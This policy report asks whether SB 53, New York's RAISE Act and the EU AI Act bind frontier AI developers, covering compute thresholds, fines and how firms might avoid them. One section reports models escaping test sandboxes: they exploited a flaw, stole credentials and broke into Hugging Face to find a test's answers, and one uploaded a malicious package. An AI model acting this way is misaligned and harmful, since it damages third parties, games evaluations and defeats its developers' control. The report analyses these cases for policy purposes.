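# Do AI governance rules bind the developers that matter?

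## The claim and how to test it

AI governance is the set of laws, permits, licences and voluntary commitments through which governments and companies try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Most of it is recent. California and the European Union now have statutes for the most capable AI models. The United States requires licences to export advanced chips, and some American towns and counties have banned data centers, the warehouses of chips where companies train and run their models. Much of this activity is aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

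Critics who say that the rules miss the developers that matter may mean that the cost of the rules falls on small developers, or that rules aimed at the largest developers do not change what those developers do. People often conflate these complaints, but they require different evidence, and the first usually calls for lighter rules while the second calls for stronger ones.

Investors in young companies make the complaint about small developers most often. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, wrote that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated legal framework and a startup cannot. Perault heads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and so has a financial interest in the argument. His colleague Guido Appenzeller wrote in a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* that the entire company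 may be seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law, and that writing one impact report would slow them down substantially. The argument rests on a fixed cost that is trivial for Google but a large share of a seven-person company's budget. Good numbers are scarce. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could take up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system, but that estimate dates from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act.

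Lawmakers' answer is to leave small companies out. Perault recalled legislators telling a16z that they had never intended their bills to cover small firms. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Michigan's House Bill 4668, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, would cover only developers that spent at least $100 million over the previous year and had put at least $5 million into one model. Appenzeller objects that such thresholds don't reliably exclude startups, because some very small teams raise more than $100 million, and a startup that builds on someone else's open model may not know how much training went into it. This is a real drafting problem, and one reason a16z prefers revenue thresholds, but it concerns a few unusually rich startups rather than small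 developers in general.

No exemption can answer the other complaint, that a law achieves nothing if the few companies it covers carry on as before. Some of the evidence for this complaint comes from supporters of the rules. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said that it codified the companies' voluntary commitments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is a little more guarded and refers to practices that major companies "already claim to follow".

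SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law sets no minimum standard for the framework. A company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. It could also drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy.

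### Which developers matter

"Developers that matter" could reasonably mean at least three groups: the companies with the most capable models, those with the most computing power, or those able to build the largest data centers.

American companies build the most capable models, and Chinese companies follow closely. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. The gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, has averaged four months since Epoch AI began its 2026 comparison in January.

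Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. One multiplication or addition of two decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. People write this total as a power of ten, such as 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) or 10^25 (a tenth of that). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 4 × 10^15 operations a second, according to Appenzeller. Ten thousand H100s running at that rate would reach 10^26 in 29 days, but the rate is a theoretical peak, and real training takes several times as long.

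Regulators like training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Several laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer takes on legal duties. In SB 53 the threshold is 10^26 operations. But models with similar capabilities can now differ greatly in training compute. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 scores 147 on the capabilities index with roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, a figure that Epoch AI marks as speculative. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3.2 model five months later and scored 146 with about 4 × 10^24, less than a hundredth as much. Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations.

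Epoch AI measures a company's total stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The three probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents. The world had 12 to 16 million in operation, a range that mostly reflects uncertainty about how long new chips take to install. With the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the share was probably still under half. The share is growing, since OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025 while the world total tripled.

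These companies mostly do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes most of the world's AI compute to the hyperscalers, usually Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and sometimes Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies. The table's capability ratings come from the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between models' answers, as reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The chip counts come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the sites from its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

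| Company | Arena rating, March 2026 | Chips in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | 1.19 million | Rents nearly all its compute |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 1,495 | 0.62 million | Owns the Colossus sites in Memphis and rents one to Anthropic |
| Google | 1,494 | 1.58 million (Google DeepMind only) | Owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute |
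| OpenAI | 1,481 | 1.74 million | Rents nearly all its compute |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | No estimate | None among the largest sites |
| Amazon | Outside the top tier | No estimate | Owns New Carlisle, the largest site running in November 2026 |
| Microsoft | Outside the top tier | No estimate | Building Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest planned site |

Whether a rule binds the developers that matter depends on how we measure importance. A duty to test models applies to Anthropic but not Amazon. A limit on new power connections applies to Amazon and affects Anthropic only by leaving it less capacity to rent. DeepSeek is within 80 points of the top rating, but American county zoning rules don't affect it.

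### Four questions

The same four questions apply to a statute, an export licence or a county's ban on data centers:

1. Does the rule cover the actor?
2. Would the actor have behaved differently without the rule?
3. Does the actor have a cheaper way round?
4. What does a breach cost, compared with what it gains?

Which developers a rule covers depends on its definitions, and even a sensible definition can miss important developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, warned that thresholds based on a developer's size may overlook key players such as DeepSeek. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be relatively small by head count. The report also found clear faults in training compute as a measure, since it ignores how widely people use a model and needs frequent updating as algorithms improve, but concluded that compute may still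 be the most attractive of the cost-based measures.

Following the second question, this report calls a rule binding if it makes an actor behave differently from how it would have behaved without the rule. Lawyers use the word for any rule that a court can enforce. Under this report's definition, a voluntary promise can be binding, and a statute can fail to be.

High compliance is therefore weak evidence that a rule binds. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives the example of the international whaling treaties, which for most of their history set total catch quotas at roughly what the whaling industry already wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect (except by the Soviet Union, which later turned out to have falsified its data), but the quotas changed almost nothing. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about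 compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that this is common because states often write treaties that require little more than they would do anyway. Companies that help shape the rules for their industry can do the same.

Most drivers break speed limits, but they still drive more slowly than they would without them. Montana provided something close to an experiment when it replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably. Raustiala reports that in the first months, the share of motorists driving faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5%. So the old limit had held some people back, though fewer than its supporters might have guessed. No such experiment exists for most AI rules, so we can only compare what a company did with a best guess at what it would have done without the rule. The best evidence for that guess is the company's earlier conduct and the conduct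 of competitors the rule doesn't cover.

The guess also has to cover the future. Anthropic argued for SB 53 on the grounds that competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs, and that a law would stop them. When it published its compliance plan, it added that commitments now "can't be abandoned quietly later". On this view, a rule that matches current practice changes nothing today but starts to bind when a company wants to cut back. The argument holds only if the law sets a minimum that developers can't lower themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a developer can lower its own minimum by publishing a new policy. If so, the law guarantees only that any cutback will be public.

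A company that falls under a rule may still avoid it by regulatory arbitrage, which means moving, relabeling or restructuring an activity so that a stricter rule no longer applies. For example, a developer can avoid a compute threshold by training a model to just below it and then fine-tuning the model, which means training it further for particular tasks. The resulting system can be as capable as one above the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes also covering models whose fine-tuning uses more than 15% of the training compute. Developers have a financial reason to restructure training only if doing so costs less than complying.

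### What a breach is worth

Suppose an AI company called Halden has $5 billion in annual revenue and a model ready for release, but a rule requires three months of outside safety testing first. The tests would cost $4 million and the delay would cost $30 million in lost profit, so compliance would cost $34 million. Halden's lawyers put the chance that the regulator discovers a breach and fines the company at 20%. The fine is $10 million, so the expected fine is $2 million. If Halden considers only money, it will break the rule, because it expects to come out $32 million ahead.

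Better detection would not change this, because a $10 million fine would cost less than compliance even if it were certain. At a 20% chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $170 million to make compliance cheaper. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, so the number of violations matters as much as the cap.

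But fines are rarely the whole cost. Suppose a company that is fined also loses a government contract worth $200 million in profit. Breaking the rule then has an expected cost of 0.2 × $210 million, or $42 million, and compliance becomes the better choice. Now suppose Halden's engineers can bring the model just under the rule's compute threshold for $3 million.

| Halden's option | Calculation | Expected cost |
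|---|---|---|
| Comply | $4 million + $30 million | $34 million |
| Break the rule, with a fine only | 20% × $10 million | $2 million |
| Break the rule, with a fine and a lost contract | 20% × $210 million | $42 million |
| Restructure to escape the rule | Engineering cost | $3 million |

With the contract at stake, Halden would comply until it had a workaround that served it better than either complying or breaking the rule. If Halden had always planned to run the same three months of tests, complying would add no costs, and it would have a perfect record even though the rule had changed nothing.

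Under the same rule, a startup with $2 million in the bank could not pay for the tests or survive the fine, so it would drop the product. Both complaints would then be true of one rule, which stops the small company and doesn't change what the large one does.

An expected-cost calculation leaves out some reasons for compliance. Employees may refuse to take part in a breach or may report it, and some managers obey the law because it is the law. Raustiala mentions the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that illegality can rule out an option whatever the other reasons in its favor. The calculation is still a useful warning, because a rule that relies on goodwill is weakest when competition is most intense.

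### Rules that stop only speculators

A rule can fail to bind frontier developers and still be worth having. Some data center proposals are speculative, with no committed customer, financing or equipment, and their sponsors often file them to hold a place in a queue. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes "phantom data centers" that have sought energy allocations without firm construction plans, which makes it harder to tell where development is happening. A deposit or proof-of-financing rule would remove many of these proposals and cost a company like Microsoft almost nothing. Utilities could then plan for real demand, and ratepayers would be less likely to pay for power lines to sites that are never built.

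Whether that counts as success depends on the rule's purpose. If the purpose was an honest queue, the rule has worked. If its sponsors promised to slow the largest AI companies, it has failed, and it may even have helped them by removing competitors for electricity.

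## California's frontier AI law

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, and relies mostly on disclosure. Governor Newsom signed it a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down promptly.

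The case for disclosure starts from how little governments know. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets the companies, which hold most of the technical knowledge, design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose enough for the state to check their claims. By this reasoning, the law can succeed without changing how anyone builds a model, as long as it produces evidence that later laws can use. That standard is reasonable, but meeting it requires the duty to report to cover the most informative events, and in 2026 it didn't cover many of them.

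### Whom the law covers

The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to train one. A company remains a frontier developer even if it later releases only smaller models. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a rich parent company from avoiding the threshold by housing its AI lab in a small subsidiary. Anthropic meets the revenue test, since it took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone.

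A capable developer such as DeepSeek can fall outside the law. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's V3.2 model took about 1/25 of the compute needed to come under it. Unless DeepSeek has trained a much larger model, it has no obligations under the law.

The law sets up no register of training runs, so each company works out for itself whether a model crosses the threshold, and outsiders can only estimate whether it does.

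Earlier versions of the bill were broader and stricter. One version, according to a California Assembly analysis, let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation to keep the law up to date with the technology. Legislators removed that power before the final votes in September 2025. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

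Excluding the smaller models became the most important of the changes once leading companies could build frontier models below the compute threshold. It may have looked like a technicality in 2025, when many people expected each generation of leading models to need far more compute than the last.

### What covered companies must do

Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the law's name for a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, whether outsiders assess the risks, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version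 with a justification.

SB 53 differs from a voluntary promise because a company that ignores its own framework now breaks state law. However, the law still sets no minimum standard for that framework.

The framework covers only catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

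Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic information such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Most leading companies were already publishing similar documents, usually called system cards, so this requirement changes little for them.

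Large developers must also send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This duty is more likely to bind because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and a system card published at release comes too late to warn anyone about that period.

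Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute's text in the legal database Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. California's public records law doesn't apply to these reports. Beginning in January 2027, the public will instead get an annual summary that combines the incidents and doesn't name the companies.

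SB 53's whistleblower rules cover employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections matter because most of what SB 53 requires is hard to check from outside, and an employee may be the only person able to report that a company isn't following its published framework.

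The table shows which duties apply to the company and which apply to the individual model. The last column shows how SB 53 applies to a smaller model from a company it already covers.

| Duty | Who owes it | What it attaches to | Same company's model below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | The company, for its frontier models | The framework need not cover it |
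| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Each new or substantially modified frontier model | No report required |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk | Large frontier developers | The company's frontier models | No summary required |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The company's frontier models | Encouraged but not required |
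| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | The company as an employer | Protection continues |

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three states because all three regulate through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois followed with SB 315. Ziosi and the other Carnegie contributors credit SB 53 with inspiring both laws.

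A developer like OpenAI can comply in a second and third state at little extra cost, since one framework can serve all three with some editing. A shorter deadline also has limited benefit, because a 72-hour rule produces earlier reports only of events that count as incidents.

### Most Claude models fall below the line

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations, which puts them below SB 53's threshold. Kaplan wrote that in many cases they "used considerably less". According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish then clarified that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run. SB 53 also counts that later training, so Anthropic's figure can be compared directly with the legal threshold.

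In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). Some later models probably were, but most of the 2026 releases still stayed under the 10^26 threshold.

Anthropic's statement doesn't name the models above or below the 10^26-operation threshold. In a reply to backslashN, the LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having taken more than 10^26 operations. These are Anthropic's most capable models. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos is reserved for approved organisations. Nesov guessed that Opus 5.5 is also above the threshold and that several earlier Opus models are below it. He is an outsider inferring this from the statement's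 wording and estimates of Anthropic's costs, and his earlier guess for the Opus 4 models was too high.

If he is right, SB 53 still applies to Anthropic as a company. Anthropic is a frontier developer because it has trained one model above the threshold, and its revenue makes it a large one. It must keep a published framework and follow it for Mythos and Fable. It must also publish transparency reports on both models, report critical incidents involving them, and send the state its assessments of the risks from using them internally. Staff who manage catastrophic risk keep their whistleblower protections.

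The law does not bind developers on most of the other releases. Anthropic could release a Claude model below the threshold with no transparency report. It could also leave that model out of its framework, or include it and then break the framework's commitments, without breaching SB 53. If the model caused a serious accident, the statute would only "encourage" a report.

Anthropic is unlikely to cut back its disclosures soon, since it published system cards before SB 53 existed and its business customers expect them. But Anthropic has argued that a statute would stop developers from cutting back, and SB 53 does not do this for models trained with less than 10^26 operations because it does not require disclosures for them.

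There is little reason to think that any company keeps its models small to avoid SB 53. Complying costs a company of Anthropic's size very little, and it would lose more by holding back a more capable model than it would save by writing a shorter compliance document. The models fall below the law's threshold because training methods improved, so anti-avoidance rules would do little to close the gap.

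A lower threshold would restore some of the law's lost coverage. The EU uses 10^25 operations, and the same threshold in California would cover any Claude model that needed between 10^25 and 10^26. It would still miss DeepSeek's V3.2, which needed about 4 × 10^24. More companies would also count as frontier developers. Those with revenue under $500 million would owe only the lighter duties, but they are the group a16z says it wants to protect.

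Alternatively, legislators could use compute only to decide which companies the law covers, then apply its duties to every general-purpose model those companies release. If Mythos is above the compute threshold, Anthropic would then have to report on each new Claude model because it had trained Mythos. Legislators moved SB 53 in the opposite direction when they removed smaller models from the bill.

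### Why compute has become a weaker sign of capability

If a company trains two models with the same methods and data, the one trained with ten times as many operations will normally be better. But a legal threshold applies to models that different companies built in different years with different methods, and the same number of operations now produces a much more capable model than it did when legislators first wrote 10^26 into a bill.

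Part of the change comes from more efficient training. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 tripled what Anthropic gets from each operation in the main training run. If so, a model that would have taken 3 × 10^26 operations with the old methods now takes 10^26, and another tripling would cut that to about 3 × 10^25. A fixed threshold therefore covers a smaller share of models at any given level of capability, even if no developer tries to avoid it.

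Reinforcement learning has also loosened the connection between training compute and capability. In pretraining, the main training run, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as fixing a piece of software, a program or another model grades the attempts, and further training makes the successful approaches more likely. Kaplan describes this as the stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. How much a model gains depends heavily on the quality of the tasks and the grading. A count of operations includes the computation used in this stage but doesn't measure that quality.

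Distillation raises a different difficulty, since it lets a small model benefit from the computation spent on a large one. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, has it write millions of worked answers, and then uses 3 × 10^25 operations to train a smaller model on those answers. The smaller model may perform nearly as well as the large one on many tasks. SB 53 counts the computation used in a model's original training run and later modifications. On the most natural reading, this excludes the large model's training from the smaller model's total, which leaves the smaller model well under the threshold.

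Unlike SB 53, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million.

Finally, a model can gain capability after training ends. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in 10% of attempts, and an automatic test shows which solutions work. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. With 44 attempts it is 99%, with no additional training compute. This calculation overstates the typical gain, because real attempts often fail for the same reason and many tasks have no automatic test. Hacking is one of the areas where it applies best, since it is clear whether a break-in worked.

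In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) describes this use of computation after training as one of three ways in which capability has become less tied to the training run. Developers can also connect a modest model to tools and a persistent memory, which lets it carry out long tasks that it couldn't complete in a single answer. And they can compress a capable model until it runs on a consumer's own computer. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts or reasons at greater length. This hundredfold gap is an illustration rather than a measurement, but even a tenfold gap would be as large as the difference between California's threshold and the EU's.

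Ansari still considers training compute useful as a first screen for models that deserve attention. SB 53 gives it a larger role. A model below the law's compute threshold is exempt from nearly all its requirements, and no regulator can extend them to that model, even if its test results are alarming.

Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, writing that the bill looked only at "the most expensive and large-scale models" and could give the public a false sense of security. The law he later signed uses the same 10^26 threshold.

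### Models that left their test environments

The first large test of the reporting duty came in July 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had run more than 17,000 automated actions against its systems in a few hours. Days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives the most detailed account of how this happened and why the law didn't apply.

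OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. They ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service that fetches software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, gained wider permissions, and moved across OpenAI's research network to a computer with internet access. According to OpenAI, they then inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the test's answers, and broke in using stolen credentials among other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

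Pho reported in September that the state did not consider this a reportable incident (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the reason becomes clear when the facts are set against each of them:

- **Stolen weights.** Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results. Nobody took OpenAI's weights.
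- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk becomes real, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The intrusion came nowhere near that.
- **Loss of control.** A developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but nobody was hurt.
- **Deceiving the developer.** A model uses deceptive techniques to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody has to be hurt, but the deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

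KQED concluded that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is open to challenge because the statute exempts evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking. A lawyer could argue that breaking out of the sandbox was not part of the test. But the state would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI, and exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception.

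The Hugging Face intrusion fell outside the law mainly because of how the law defines an incident. The compute threshold also limits reporting. If OpenAI's models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the company would have owed no report even if someone had died. Lowering the threshold without changing the definition would have made no difference in July.

SB 1047 would probably have produced a different result. It defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and it included cases where a model acted on its own in ways no user had asked for. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident. Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong, though unfinished. By September he was telling Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

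Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, which makes the provision on models deceiving their developers hard to apply. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests. By November, the governor's office counted "dozens" of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

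SB 53 did not clearly require a report on any of these incidents unless it injured someone. The public knows about them because the companies, or their victims, chose to disclose them. Voluntary disclosure does not make a reporting duty unnecessary. In July only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and Meta and Google did not confirm theirs until later in the summer. Nobody outside the companies can say how many other incidents went unmentioned, and a reporting duty is most valuable for incidents that companies would not otherwise disclose.

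California requires companies that suffer certain data breaches to tell the people affected. If the intruders had copied customers' personal data, Hugging Face could therefore have been legally required to disclose the break-in, even though SB 53 did not require the company whose models carried it out to do so.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). One plausible motive is that a company that has already disclosed its worst incident loses little when its competitors have to disclose theirs. Another is that lawmakers who feel they have been kept informed may be slower to demand something harsher. Whatever its motive, OpenAI, one of the companies that SB 53 regulates most directly, thought the law too weak within eight months of its taking effect.

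### What a breach costs

The penalties in SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), a large developer can face a civil penalty for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. The amount of each penalty depends on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million. Only the attorney general can bring a case. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must also publish reports and disclose incidents, but this section sets no fine if it doesn't.

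SB 53 would apply to a startup only if it used more than 10^26 operations on a single model, and even then the startup would face light duties and no fine. This largely answers the complaint that California's law burdens small developers.

The maximum penalty is tiny for the large developers. Anthropic's securities filing reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, it takes just under eight minutes of revenue to cover the maximum penalty and about 23 minutes to cover New York's $3 million penalty for a repeat violation.

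The total penalty depends on how violations are counted, and the statute doesn't specify whether a company that ignores its framework for a month commits one violation or thirty. If a court found 100 violations and imposed the maximum for each, the $100 million total would equal about 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue.

If one new model brought in a tenth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, each day of sales would be worth about $18 million. A company that skipped a safety assessment to release such a model a week sooner would take in roughly $130 million, while the maximum fine for one breach of its framework is $1 million. Some of that revenue would otherwise have arrived a week later, and some would have come from customers of the older models, but the company's gain would still far exceed the fine.

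Breaking the law can cost a company more than the fine, as the example of Halden showed. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If a court found that a listed company had misled the public about its safety practices, shareholders could sue for far more than $1 million, and business customers and government agencies might leave. For large developers, SB 53 probably works mainly by making a broken safety promise a violation that a court can confirm, and the damage would come from how others react to that finding.

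The law can be enforced only if someone brings a case. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as its first to reach "high" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model with high cybersecurity capability could also work independently for long periods, which it said this model could not do. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office declined to say whether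 it was investigating.

The accusation shows how hard the central duty is to enforce. To win, the attorney general would have to persuade a court to reject OpenAI's reading of its own framework. The duty to follow a framework covers only frontier models, so the office might also have to prove that GPT-5.3-Codex took more than 10^26 operations to train, and companies rarely publish their training compute. Meanwhile, OpenAI could rewrite the disputed passage, as long as it published the new version and gave a reason. Companies therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks, which are safer for them than precise ones.

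California has started to add outside checks through two laws that, according to Moses, build up the AI auditing industry. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of independent, government-credentialed organisations that can assess models. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit.

In September Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up that work and to recommend stronger rules. The recommendations, published on November 18 and listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), go well beyond SB 53. The state would set minimum safety standards itself, and companies would have to accept independent testing during training, development and deployment. Developers would report more kinds of incident and prepare ways to shut their models down. In an emergency, the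 state could order an immediate shutdown, which LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) calls a "kill switch". The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

These proposals address most of the weaknesses exposed in 2026. A company couldn't lower a minimum set by the state, and a wider reporting duty could cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. But according to the release, the baseline standards would apply to all AI companies. Taken literally, that includes the seven-person startups that SB 53 doesn't cover. The complaint about small developers has little force against SB 53, but it would have much more against a law that included them.

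They are also still recommendations. Moses notes that a California bill normally takes effect in the January after it passes, unless two-thirds of the legislature votes to make it urgent. Without an urgency vote, a bill that passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Until then, a company can lawfully release a frontier model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train without filing any documents under SB 53. Moses also notes that a federal task force on AI litigation is already targeting the state's AI laws.

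## The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models

The European Union already has two of the powers that California's officials recommended in November, to have models independently tested and to stop a company from offering one. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Most of the Act regulates particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices, but one part covers general-purpose AI models, the kind behind products like ChatGPT and Claude. The rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026 but kept these rules on their original schedule, National Law Review reported.

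### How the Act sorts models

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip the documentation.

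The Act imposes heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", a legal label for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so a Claude model that took 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's strictest rules and outside most of SB 53.

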